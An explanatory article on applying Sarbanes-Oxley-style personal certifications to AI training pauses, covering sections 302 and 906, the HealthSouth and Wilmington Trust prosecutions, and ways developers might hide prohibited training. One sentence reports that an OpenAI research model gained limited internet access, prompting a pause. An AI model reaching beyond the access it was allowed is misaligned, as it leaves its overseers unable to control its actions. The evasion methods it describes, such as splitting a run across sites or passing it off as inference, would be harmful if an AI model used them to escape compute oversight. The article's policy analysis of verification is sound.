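# Personal compliance certifications for AI training pauses, modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley

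## What is a training-pause certification, and what is it meant to do?

A training-pause certification is a signed statement by a named person at an AI company that the company has not done any training that a pause forbids. The signatory faces a penalty if they know the statement is untrue. The idea comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US statute that makes the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies sign for the accuracy of their companies' financial reports. Those who knowingly sign for a false report can go to prison. Some people who want to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI models would like to require similar statements about what a company did with its computers.

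*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research under an imagined international agreement. One is a certification modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies would periodically submit statements from several employees, for instance five or more from different divisions, that no forbidden research was under way or planned. Scher rates the measure as cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. That seems right for a state running a secret laboratory, but it is less conclusive for an ordinary company with lawyers, shareholders and employees who fear prison.

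### What training involves and what a pause stops

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of the day, and the companies that train them are usually called developers. A model consists largely of its weights, an enormous list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in vast quantities of text and other data, and the developer's computers adjust the weights after each attempt to improve later predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

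Both stages need very large amounts of computing power, or "compute". *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint by researchers who think a global pause is feasible, says a model well beyond the current frontier would require hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between rival countries, divides a developer's compute among three uses that draw on the same chips: serving customers (which engineers call inference), research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. In Gan's worked example, a developer at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. These figures are assumed, but they give an idea of how much a data centre might still have to do after capability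 research stopped.

A training pause is a commitment or a legal duty to stop specified kinds of AI training for a period or until a condition is met. The text of each pause defines which training is prohibited, and these definitions vary considerably. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale training went on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay that also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), so a developer can delay one training run and still reject a general pause. Gan examines a scenario with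 a much broader pause, in which the United States and China halt frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, with inspectors counting chips during the halt.

### Why outsiders cannot easily see whether a pause holds

A developer that kept training while its rivals stopped would pull ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan finds the same temptation between countries. Both gain from a joint pause, but each still has a reason to advance in secret. The temptation grows over time because companies keep installing chips. In Gan's illustrative figures, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, and the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months at the start to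 5.74 months two years in. The same mechanism applies to companies, so a developer that had bought more chips to serve customers could finish a forbidden run faster.

Establishing what a large data centre's chips are doing is much harder than finding the data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how one government might check that another's known chips were not carrying out a large training run. Electricity use is unlikely to be a dependable sign if the adversary wants to disguise it. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run a sample to check it, but they would need a facility that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A cheating government could also spread the run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart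 assume an adversary state willing to spend billions on evasion, so the problem should be easier when a government inspects companies on its own soil. They stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology, but somebody still has to grant that access.

A ban on giant training runs is far easier to check than a ban on the research that makes them worthwhile. *Mint* points out that anyone training far beyond the frontier would have to convince the world for a long time that a huge fleet of chips was doing something else, such as inference. Scher cites research on the algorithmic improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

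For now the public depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Brundage (2026), a paper on frontier AI auditing, starts from the observation that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 23 October the company said this training had resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

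Even when outsiders cannot see a large violation, a fair number of the company's employees will know about it, because somebody has to reserve the chips, prepare the data, watch the run for faults and approve the bill. A certification is meant to draw out what those employees know. Scher has three kinds of violator in mind: states with hidden data centres, established developers that the authorities know about and that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. A government can get certifications only from staff at projects it knows about, such as those at established developers.

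### Promises, audits and whistleblowers

A training-pause certification, at least in its plainest form, is a statement that a certain thing did not happen between two dates, and one identifiable person answers for its truth. Developers' existing promises about training and safety are made by the company and concern the future. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described developers' "if-then commitments", under which a company undertakes to add protections if its models reach some dangerous level of ability, as "often relatively vague" and expressly preliminary. He was defending them, arguing that companies in a young field learn faster by trying out a rough commitment and revising it. That is a reasonable way to develop a policy but a poor basis for punishing anybody, since a company that changes its mind has not lied. Steven Adler, a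 former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about the pauses of summer 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

A certification does not provide the verification Adler asks for, because no outsider examines the company. An independent audit does, because an outside body examines the company's records and controls. Auditors can read logs and code and compare them with what the staff tell them. Scher suggests posting auditors permanently inside developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The main problems with audits concern what auditors get to see and who hires them. A House bill of July 2026 would have the largest developers retain licensed auditors, and LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own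 Referees* warns against this kind of arrangement in its title. Audits and certifications also support each other. A signatory who expects an audit has more to fear from lying, and a signed statement gives the auditor a specific claim to test.

A certification is probably most similar to a whistleblower's report, in which an insider discloses wrongdoing on his or her own initiative. Governments can pay for such reports. Scher gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also expects whistleblowers, along with ordinary intelligence gathering, to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. But whistleblowing depends on someone choosing to act, and an employee who knows of a violation and keeps quiet has generally not lied. Certification removes the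 option of keeping quiet for designated signatories, who must sign truthfully, sign falsely or decline each time a certification is due. Other employees can still keep quiet, and a whistleblower channel remains their only route for reporting a violation.

### Deterrence, refusal and easier prosecution

A certification might help enforce a pause in three separate ways, which people tend to conflate when they argue about the idea.

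Certification deters a violation when an executive who might have approved a secret training run refuses because he could go to prison, where before he would have thought about a fine for the company. For this to work, the signatory needs enough authority to stop the run, or at least to make it awkward, and has to believe that discovery is a real possibility. The threat must also add something to whatever penalty the pause already carries. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would shrink the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, that reduction comes from the ban, and certification should be credited only with preventing violations that the ban alone would not have stopped. Deterred violations leave no record, so counting cases will not show whether deterrence works. Testing it requires comparing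 the behavior of people who had to sign with that of similar people who did not.

A certification can expose prohibited training when an honest signatory who knows about it refuses to sign, and the missing signature prompts questions that bring out the violation. This can work without the threat of prison, although the threat gives an honest employee a respectable reason to say no to the boss. The signatory does have to know about the training run, and someone outside the company has to notice the missing signature and ask about it. If no one does, management can find a more obliging colleague to sign.

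Scher's proposal of five or more signatories is attractive because each additional signatory makes a refusal more likely. Suppose that all five know of a violation and that each independently has a 20% chance of refusing to sign. The chance that at least one refuses is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single signatory. It is optimistic to assume that all five know and that they decide independently. Colleagues under the same pressure tend to give way together, and if only one of the five knows, the chance is again 20%. The relevant evidence on refusal is how often people who had to certify something declined, what happened to them, and whether the truth came out as a result.

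A certification makes a violation easier to prosecute, but this helps only once the violation has come to light some other way. Without a certification, prosecutors have to work out who ordered the training run, what those people understood the pause to forbid, and which law they broke. There may be no such law if the pause was only the company's own commitment. With a certification, prosecutors have a signed, dated statement, and must show that it was false and that the signatory had the knowledge or intent the law requires. Evidence on this benefit would come from court records, including how many people prosecutors charged with false certification, how many they convicted, and whether the charge achieved anything that existing fraud laws could not.

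Success in one of these ways implies little about the others. An executive's refusal to sign could expose a violation even if no prosecutor ever used the law. Prosecutors could win every case and still deter nobody if they brought only one a decade. The three can also conflict. A heavy penalty for knowingly signing a false statement gives executives a motive to avoid finding out about violations, and an executive who has arranged not to be told can sign without knowingly lying. Nothing then deters the training run, nobody refuses to sign, and the prosecutor has no case against the signer.

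Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the model for training-pause certifications, to make it harder for executives to claim they had not known about wrongdoing at their companies. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 and WorldCom, a telephone company, in July 2002, both after large accounting frauds. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress that he had not known anything was wrong, and WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers later told a jury much the same.

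The February 2026 preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* argues that AI developers now work under the same conditions that produced the frauds behind the original Act: they know far more than outsiders, have reasons to distort the truth, and report on themselves without independent checks. It proposes personal certification alongside independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls (a company's own procedures for keeping accurate records and catching errors and breaches). The original Act already applies to at least one developer. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so its chief executive and finance chief are now subject to the Act's certification rules for the company's accounts, though not for its training runs.

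## What do Sarbanes-Oxley sections 302 and 906 make executives sign?

The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company each sign two certificates with every quarterly and annual report. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the longer one, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces mainly through civil cases. Section 906 requires the shorter one, and an officer who signs it knowing that the report is false can go to prison. The law requires two certificates because the Senate's bill already included section 302 when Senators Joseph Biden and Orrin Hatch added section 906 by amendment, as Biden explained in an analysis he placed in the Congressional Record (2003).

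### The sworn statements of 2002

The SEC tried a simpler version of this certification a month before the Act passed. On 27 June 2002 it used its investigative powers to order the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. The order covered 947 companies, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002).

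Each officer could either sign the SEC's text exactly as written or file a sworn account of the facts that made it incorrect. The text, set out in the SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), covered the latest annual report and the main filings since. The officer attested, "to the best of my knowledge", that none of them had contained an untrue statement of a material fact or misled readers by omitting one. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Officers also declared whether they had reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and auditors. They signed before a notary. A newly appointed chief executive had to sign for a predecessor's reports, but only to his or her own knowledge.

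SEC staff told officers to stop adding even harmless phrases such as "as defined below". The SEC posted every statement on its website, separating those that followed the exact text from "all others". Officers who qualified their statements in a cover letter were listed among the others. Information Age (2002) reported that lawyers thought a false statement could bring perjury charges as well as civil claims for fraud.

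The permanent certificates kept the fixed wording and the publication, but officers could no longer submit a sworn explanation of why they couldn't sign. Certifications for a training pause might bring back that option. It gives an honest person who can't sign something to file, and outsiders can see at once who has used it.

### Section 302, clause by clause

In section 302, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress directed the SEC to require a certificate containing six statements. The SEC's rule took effect on 29 August 2002. Officers certify in the first person, as in Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, which begins "I, Evgeniy Ler, certify that". They may not change the wording or, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, have someone else sign under a power of attorney.

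The officer first certifies that he or she has reviewed the report. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, takes this to mean that the officer has read and understood the whole filing and could give a basis for believing each statement in it. The SEC did not expect this to take long. Its notice announcing the rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), estimated five extra hours for a foreign company's annual report, compared with the 25 hours the SEC had estimated for a response to the June order.

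The officer then makes two statements about accuracy, both "based on my knowledge". The first is that the whole report, including its descriptions of the business, contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The second is that the financial information "fairly presents" the company's condition and results in all material respects. The SEC reads "fairly presents" as a broader standard than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules. An officer who knows that the financial information misleads investors therefore cannot truthfully sign, even if the company followed every accounting rule.

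In the fourth statement, the officers accept responsibility for internal controls. They certify that they have designed the controls to bring material information to their attention, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and published their conclusions. The SEC added a wider category, "disclosure controls and procedures", which covers everything the company has to report, not only the accounts. The version that officers now sign, which CapEdge reproduces from a company filing, also lets them certify that they "caused" others to design the controls under their supervision.

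This part of the certificate is aimed at executives who arrange not to be told about problems. An officer who claims not to have known about a fraud has already signed a statement that he is responsible for a system meant to inform him of it. Three Kirkland & Ellis lawyers thought the clause would make it difficult to claim in any investigation that available information had never reached top executives (*How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions*, Business Crimes Bulletin).

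The officers then certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls. They also certify that they have identified to the auditors any material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant misstatement go unnoticed, and that they have disclosed any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves managers or employees with a significant role in the controls. Even a small fraud counts because it casts doubt on everything the person involved has checked. The sixth statement is that the report discloses any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation, including repairs.

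The SEC can take action against an officer who signs a false section 302 certificate, and investors can sue under the general rule against securities fraud. The SEC acknowledged that officers were already liable for misstatements in their companies' reports, so the section's main additions are the statements about controls and about what the officers told the auditors. The words "based on my knowledge" give signatories some protection. According to the law firm BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls*, a federal appeals court in a shareholder case known as New England Carpenters treated the certificates as opinions. The shareholders could not sue over them because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved what they signed or had failed to make a meaningful inquiry. The court also classed the statements about controls as opinion, because they expressed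 management's subjective judgment. A pause certificate would be open to the same defense where officers had to state whether controls were "effective", but less exposed where they had to state whether a training run above a specified size had taken place.

### Section 906 and its penalties

Section 906 is among the federal fraud crimes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Officers certify only that the report "fully complies" with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934's reporting requirements and that its information "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's financial condition and results. An officer who certifies this knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An officer who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. Anyone who attempts the crime or conspires in it faces the same maximum, so subordinates who never sign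 can also be prosecuted.

Neither statement in the section 906 certificate is limited to what the officer knows. Suppose a finance chief signs both certificates in good faith and the accounts turn out to be badly wrong. Her statements about accuracy under section 302 were true, because that certificate's wording covers only what she knew. Her section 906 certificate was false, but she committed no crime by signing it, because the offense is defined so that prosecutors must prove she knew the accounts were wrong.

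The difference between the two certificates suits their enforcers. The SEC can bring a civil case over a neglected duty, such as an evaluation of controls that never took place, so it needs a certificate that lists those duties. A short, flat assertion works better for a prosecutor, who has to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Biden (2002), in *Accounting Reform*, told the Senate that white-collar criminals generally weigh the benefits of a crime against the risk of being caught and imprisoned, and that they had so far found the risk worth taking.

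He also regretted that the final bill left out the chairman of the board, whom his amendment had included among the signatories. He warned that a crooked chief executive might take a different title to avoid signing. Congress did include anyone in a role "equivalent" to chief executive or finance chief.

Section 906 took effect when the president signed the Act, before anyone had settled where companies should send the certificate. Some sent theirs to the SEC as private letters. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) records that, after talks with the Justice Department, the agency required companies to attach the section 302 and section 906 certificates to their reports as exhibits.

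### What Congress left unclear

Congress did not define "knowing" or "willful". The Kirkland & Ellis lawyers start from a 1998 Supreme Court case about selling guns without a license. A person acts knowingly if he knows the facts of what he is doing, and willfully if he also knows that it is unlawful. This distinction makes sense for a gun seller who has never heard of the license. It is harder to apply to an executive who certifies that a report meets the legal requirements when he knows it doesn't, since he can hardly think this is allowed, and the lawyers could not see what "willfully" added.

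Richard Scrushy, the founder of the health-care company HealthSouth, made the same point when prosecutors charged him under section 906, and argued that the section was too vague to enforce. The government answered that for the 20-year penalty it would have to prove he also knew a statute prohibited his conduct (Salky and Rosman, 2004, *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*). Salky and Rosman expected his challenge to fail, partly because the Supreme Court had already allowed Congress to set two different penalties for the same conduct. It seems a pause statute could avoid this dispute by defining a single knowledge standard.

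Even the lower standard requires actual knowledge. Biden told the Senate that this had replaced an original "reckless" standard, and that officers who acted from ignorance, mistake, accident "or even sloppiness" would be safe. In the same speech he warned executives not to bury their heads in the sand. The Kirkland & Ellis lawyers note that courts applying other criminal statutes have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. An executive who took active steps to avoid hearing about a forbidden training run would therefore risk conviction, although prosecutors would need evidence of those steps.

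It is also unclear whether a trivial breach could make a certificate criminally false. The words "in all material respects" limit the statement about fair presentation, but nothing similar limits "fully complies". Under a literal reading, an officer who knew of a minor technical defect in a report and signed anyway would have committed a felony. The Business Crimes Bulletin article doubts that courts would accept this reading or that prosecutors would try it, but finds that the reporting requirements themselves contain no general exception for immaterial breaches. The same question would arise in a training pause if an executive learned before signing that a researcher had run one small forbidden experiment.

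Lawyers also disagreed about whether an officer may refuse to sign. Section 906's addition to the criminal code is headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to false certificates. Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, published a letter in which the Justice Department said it believed it could still prosecute an officer who willfully failed to file the certificate. It would use the criminal penalties in the 1934 Act, because the law treats a violation of Sarbanes-Oxley as a violation of that act. The letter cited a maximum sentence of 10 years, although Salky and Rosman point out that Sarbanes-Oxley had also increased the 1934 Act's penalties.

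Salky and Rosman took a gentler view. They argued that a chief executive who knows a report is wrong can hold it back until it is corrected, and that the securities laws punish the delay by fining the company $100 a day. The two views are compatible if the department's theory applies to a company that files its report without the certificate, and Salky and Rosman's applies to a company that files nothing. But an officer who refuses to sign while colleagues insist on filing is in an awkward position. Making refusal a possible crime is a serious design fault in a measure that relies on refusals to expose violations. The sworn explanation allowed in 2002 would largely fix it.

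Section 906 contains no duty to correct a certificate after discovering an error. Biden included a duty to do so immediately in his 2003 analysis, but he wrote that analysis nine months after the Act passed.

### Controls, pay and sub-certification

Under section 404, each annual report must include management's assessment of the company's internal controls over financial reporting. Management accepts responsibility for the controls, names the framework it used to judge them, and states whether they were effective at the end of the year. Under the original rule, the accounting firm that audited the accounts then had to examine this assessment and publish a report on it, called an attestation. Section 302 requires no such outside check of officers' quarterly claims about controls. Officers began signing certificates within a month of the Act's passage, but the SEC gave larger companies until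 their first financial year ending on or after 15 June 2004 to produce the section 404 report. A pause could probably follow the same order, with signatures in the first weeks and audited controls later.

Section 304 applies when a company has to restate its accounts because misconduct led to a serious breach of the reporting rules. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty report came out, and any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. The statute's text does not require that the officers knew of the misconduct or committed it, so the clawback can apply to an executive who could not be convicted under section 906. This might matter a lot at a developer that pays its leaders mainly in shares.

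Companies developed sub-certification themselves. A chief executive cannot personally check the accounts of every subsidiary, so before each report the heads of business units and departments sign internal statements about the figures they supply. Those who prepare the report may sign as well. The finance staff combine the figures into the company's accounts, and the chief executive and chief financial officer rely on these internal statements when they sign. Many companies also set up a disclosure committee, as the SEC recommended, to decide what the report must reveal.

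These statements can help a senior officer show good faith. They can also defeat a claim of ignorance, because a unit head who reports a problem in writing has put the chief executive on notice. Section 906 requires a certificate only from the two senior officers, so a manager who lies on an internal form risks losing the job, and risks prosecution if he or she conspired in the false certificate or broke another law. The Kirkland & Ellis lawyers warn that even elaborate procedures could lead to liability if they foreseeably fail to bring serious problems to the senior officers' attention.

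### Adapting the elements to a training pause

A Sarbanes-Oxley certificate accompanies a report that the company must produce anyway, under accounting rules that both signing officers know. A pause would need an equivalent report on how the developer used its computing power. The rules on national-security reviews of foreign investment are a closer model for a flat statement of compliance. According to FindLaw, the chief executive or another authorised person certifies, under the penalties for false statements to the government, that a filing complies with the law and with any agreement or condition the reviewing committee has set.

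| Element | Sarbanes-Oxley | What a training-pause version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Chief executive and finance chief, or their equivalents | People who control the chips or would know of a large run, defined by function so that a new title is no escape |
| Report behind the signature | Quarterly and annual reports | A regular report on computing power and the jobs that used it |
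| Review (302) | The officer has reviewed the report | The signatory has read the record of large jobs and can explain the basis for signing |
| Accuracy (302) | To the officer's knowledge, no material untruth or misleading omission | To the signatory's knowledge, no prohibited training between two dates and no project left out |
| Fair presentation (302 and 906) | A true overall picture, beyond compliance with accounting rules | An account that is true in substance, so that splitting or relabelling a run does not make it acceptable |
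| Controls (302) | Officers design and evaluate systems that bring them material information | A system that alerts signatories to large or unusual runs, with a test before each signature |
| Disclosure of problems (302) | Deficiencies and relevant fraud go to the auditors and audit committee | Gaps in job records and attempts at concealment go to an independent auditor and the board |
| Criminal statement (906) | Flat statement of compliance; 10 or 20 years for a false one | Flat statement of compliance, one defined knowledge standard and a threshold for trivial breaches |
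| Outside check (404) | Management assesses controls and the auditor attests | A technical auditor with access to logs, code and chips |
| Clawback (304) | Officers repay bonuses and share profits after a restatement caused by misconduct | Repayment after a proven violation, whether or not the signatory knew |
| Sub-certification (company practice) | Unit heads vouch for their own figures | Leaders of training, research and computing teams vouch for their own jobs, with a legal penalty for lying |
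| Refusal | No penalty in section 906; possible prosecution under the 1934 Act | A sworn explanation as a lawful alternative, and public notice of any missing signature |
| Correction | No duty in section 906 | A deadline for correcting a certificate after discovering an error |

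## How have false-certification prosecutions turned out?

Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with false certification under section 906, and neither of the two best-known trials produced a lasting conviction for it. They first charged Weston Smith, finance chief of the health-care company HealthSouth, who had signed after trying to avoid it and later confessed. Smith went to prison, but a jury acquitted the chief executive he had testified against.

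### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, had about 1,600 locations for surgery, imaging and rehabilitation. By about 1997 its earnings were falling short of stock-market analysts' expectations, and its executives made up the difference with false entries. The Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*, describes the method. Insiders called the shortfall "the gap" or "the hole", the false entries "dirt", and the accounting staff who met to invent them "the family". They falsified the allowance for bills that insurers would not pay in full, which raised reported revenue, and then invented assets to balance the books. They knew that the auditors questioned additions to property above a certain size, so they kept the false ones smaller. Prosecutors later put the total overstatement of earnings at about $2.7 billion over seven years.

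Smith became HealthSouth's finance chief in August 2001. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, and on 5 August Smith told a senior colleague, Bill Owens, that he could not sign the certificates and was quitting. The Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed* reports Owens's testimony at the trial of Richard Scrushy, the company's founder and chief executive. Owens said he and Scrushy hurriedly agreed on a plan to keep Smith, which Owens then explained to him. They would end the fraud, blame the resulting drop in earnings on new Medicare rules and split the company in two, with Smith moving to the surgical half, where the accounts were clean.

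The next day Smith met Scrushy in private and agreed to sign. Smith testified that Scrushy told him "we all rode in together in this pickup truck" and that they would all ride out on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*.

On 14 August 2002, both men certified HealthSouth's second-quarter report. It overstated total assets by about $1.5 billion, including about $1 billion of property, a third of the property reported, and more than $300 million of cash. It also overstated earnings for the year so far by more than $150 million. Parts of the plan did go ahead that month. The company cut its earnings by $175 million, citing Medicare, and announced that it would spin off the surgical centers. Lawsuits, investigations and hostile news reports followed.

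Smith went to the authorities about seven months after signing. According to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003), prosecutors filed charges on 19 March 2003, seven days into the investigation. FBI agents had searched the headquarters the night before. Smith agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, securities fraud and false certification. The department believed the false certification charge was the first of its kind in the country.

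The evidence against Scrushy looked overwhelming when his trial began. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five of them, all former finance chiefs, testified against him. Owens had also secretly recorded conversations for the FBI. In PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, a reporter who covered the trial said that no other recent accounting trial had five finance chiefs who could say they had discussed cooking the books with the chief executive. The defense conceded the fraud but blamed Scrushy's subordinates, arguing that they had hidden it from the company's auditors and lawyers and so could have hidden it from him as well.

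Scrushy's lawyers also attacked the witnesses personally. The Los Angeles Times' *CFO Grilled at Scrushy Trial* describes a lawyer accusing Smith of faking tears on the stand and suggesting he had turned on Scrushy to protect his wife, a senior finance executive at the company. The lawyer pointed out that Smith had invoked his right against self-incrimination 86 times at an earlier hearing. In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts.

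Later that year a judge sentenced Smith to 27 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million. JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* reported that this was the harshest sentence in the case up to then. Nine other executives had avoided prison, and three had received terms of five months, three months and one week. Prosecutors had wanted five years for Smith and said he would have deserved more if he had not come forward when he did. His lawyers said the government was making an example of him because it had lost its case against Scrushy.

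### What the certificate changed at HealthSouth

The new law frightened Smith but did not stop him from signing. He testified that he had planned to quit because of the long prison terms, and Owens testified that Smith's announcement led the executives to wind down the fraud. Both men were prosecution witnesses, Smith under a plea deal, so their accounts may have been self-serving. But the earnings cut and the spin-off were public events that fit their story. The threat of prison seems to have made the fraud harder to continue without preventing one more false report. Smith signed because his colleagues persuaded him that the wrongdoing was about to end. An engineer at an AI developer could face the same appeal from a manager who asks for one more signature and promises to shut down a forbidden training run next month.

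Smith's refusal lasted about a day, and nobody outside the company heard of it. If he had left, outsiders would have seen a finance chief resign, which happens often enough for innocent reasons, and Scrushy could have looked for someone else to sign. If a pause rule accepted a sworn explanation in place of a signature, as the SEC did in 2002, it could require the executive to file it immediately, before colleagues can persuade him or her to sign.

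Smith eventually exposed the fraud, and his lawyers argued that it might never have come out otherwise. Having signed a false certificate may have contributed to his decision to confess, but it is hard to tell how much. HealthSouth was already facing lawsuits and investigations by then, and Smith was also responsible for several years of earlier fraud.

The certificate was useful to prosecutors against Smith, who admitted everything, but of little use against Scrushy, who denied it. Both men had signed for the same report, and by the time of the trial everyone agreed that it was false. The dispute was over what Scrushy knew, which his signature could not settle. The order in which the two cases ended could also have discouraged signatories at other companies from confessing. In 2005, Smith, the finance chief who came forward, was sentenced to 27 months after Scrushy, the chief executive who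 went to trial, had been acquitted.

### Counting the cases

The Justice Department does not seem to have published a total for prosecutions under section 906, which is section 1350 in the criminal code and most court papers. The closest source is a fact sheet on the task force that President Bush set up in July 2002 to coordinate corporate-fraud cases. By its fifth anniversary, the task force claimed 1,236 convictions, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers (the Department of Justice's *President's Corporate Fraud Task Force Marks Five Years of Ensuring Corporate Integrity*, 2007). It had charged more than 50 defendants under section 1348, a securities-fraud offense created by the same Act. It gave no number for false certification, writing only that it had charged "defendants".

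Plourd (2007) reported in the finance magazine CFO that only three finance chiefs had been convicted of violating Sarbanes-Oxley directly. That is about 6% of the 53 on the task force's list, if the list includes all three. The share convicted of false certification could be even lower, because the Act also created other crimes.

Timing explains some of this, because many of the frauds on the task force's list were over, or nearly over, before anyone had to sign a certificate. For example, the network-equipment company Enterasys inflated its revenue in a quarter that ended in September 2001, and eight of its former officers pleaded guilty or were found guilty at trial. Prosecutors could not have charged them with false certification for that quarter. The 2007 figures are therefore weaker evidence of prosecutors' preferences than they appear to be.

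But the charge did not become common once newer frauds reached the courts. Four years after the Act, Madigan found in *SOX* that "just a handful of cases" had gone to court for violations of it. A law firm's summary of press coverage at the ten-year mark, *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), called the threat of jail "totally unused". Smith's guilty plea shows that this is wrong, but the description is fair for the largest financial firms after the 2008 crisis, where prosecutors had not brought any criminal case against a top executive.

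Even the securities-fraud offense is a small part of federal prosecutors' work. TRAC's statistics page *18 USC Sec. 1348* shows 25 prosecutions and 11 convictions under it in the 2026 fiscal year up to June. False certification has no comparable public tally, and the known cases are scattered and usually also involve fraud charges.

In one of these cases, according to a note by the law firm Stinson Leonard Street, an indictment accused an executive of filing a report with a certificate that carried someone else's falsified signature and of later signing a false certificate himself. Prosecutors used section 906 for only some of the false certificates. The firm guessed that the charge requires the wrongdoer to have signed the certificate himself, so a person who forges a colleague's signature has to be charged with fraud instead. A pause statute could close this gap by making it a crime to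 submit a false certificate in anyone's name.

### Wilmington Trust and the problem of ambiguous rules

In May 2018, a jury convicted David Gibson, finance chief of the Delaware bank Wilmington Trust, on three counts of false certification, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2018) recorded when it refused to overturn the verdict. He and three other officers were tried together on charges of hiding bad loans from regulators and shareholders. The jury found all four guilty of conspiracy, securities fraud, nine counts of making false statements to regulators and four of making false entries in bank records. The court sentenced Gibson to six years in prison and a $300,000 fine but let him stay free while he appealed, according to WGMD's *Third Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses Convictions of 4 Wilmington Trust Officers*.

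He won the appeal in January 2021. The case concerned how the bank had reported past-due loans, and the appeals court held that the reporting requirement was ambiguous. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the officers' statements were false "under each objectively reasonable interpretation" of the requirement (Judge Cheryl Ann Krause, quoted in Law360, 2021), and they had not. The court ordered acquittals on the false-statement and certification counts and sent the conspiracy and securities-fraud counts back for a possible new trial, according to Delaware Business Now's *Convictions of former Wilmington Trust executives tossed* (2021).

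David Weiss, the federal prosecutor for Delaware, objected that the rule protects even a defendant who never believed the innocent interpretation and meant to lie all along (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware, *Statement of U.S. Attorney David C. Weiss*). He then decided against a new trial. In a statement reproduced by Possley, he cited the practical effects of the ruling and other demands on his office, including violent crime and opioid deaths.

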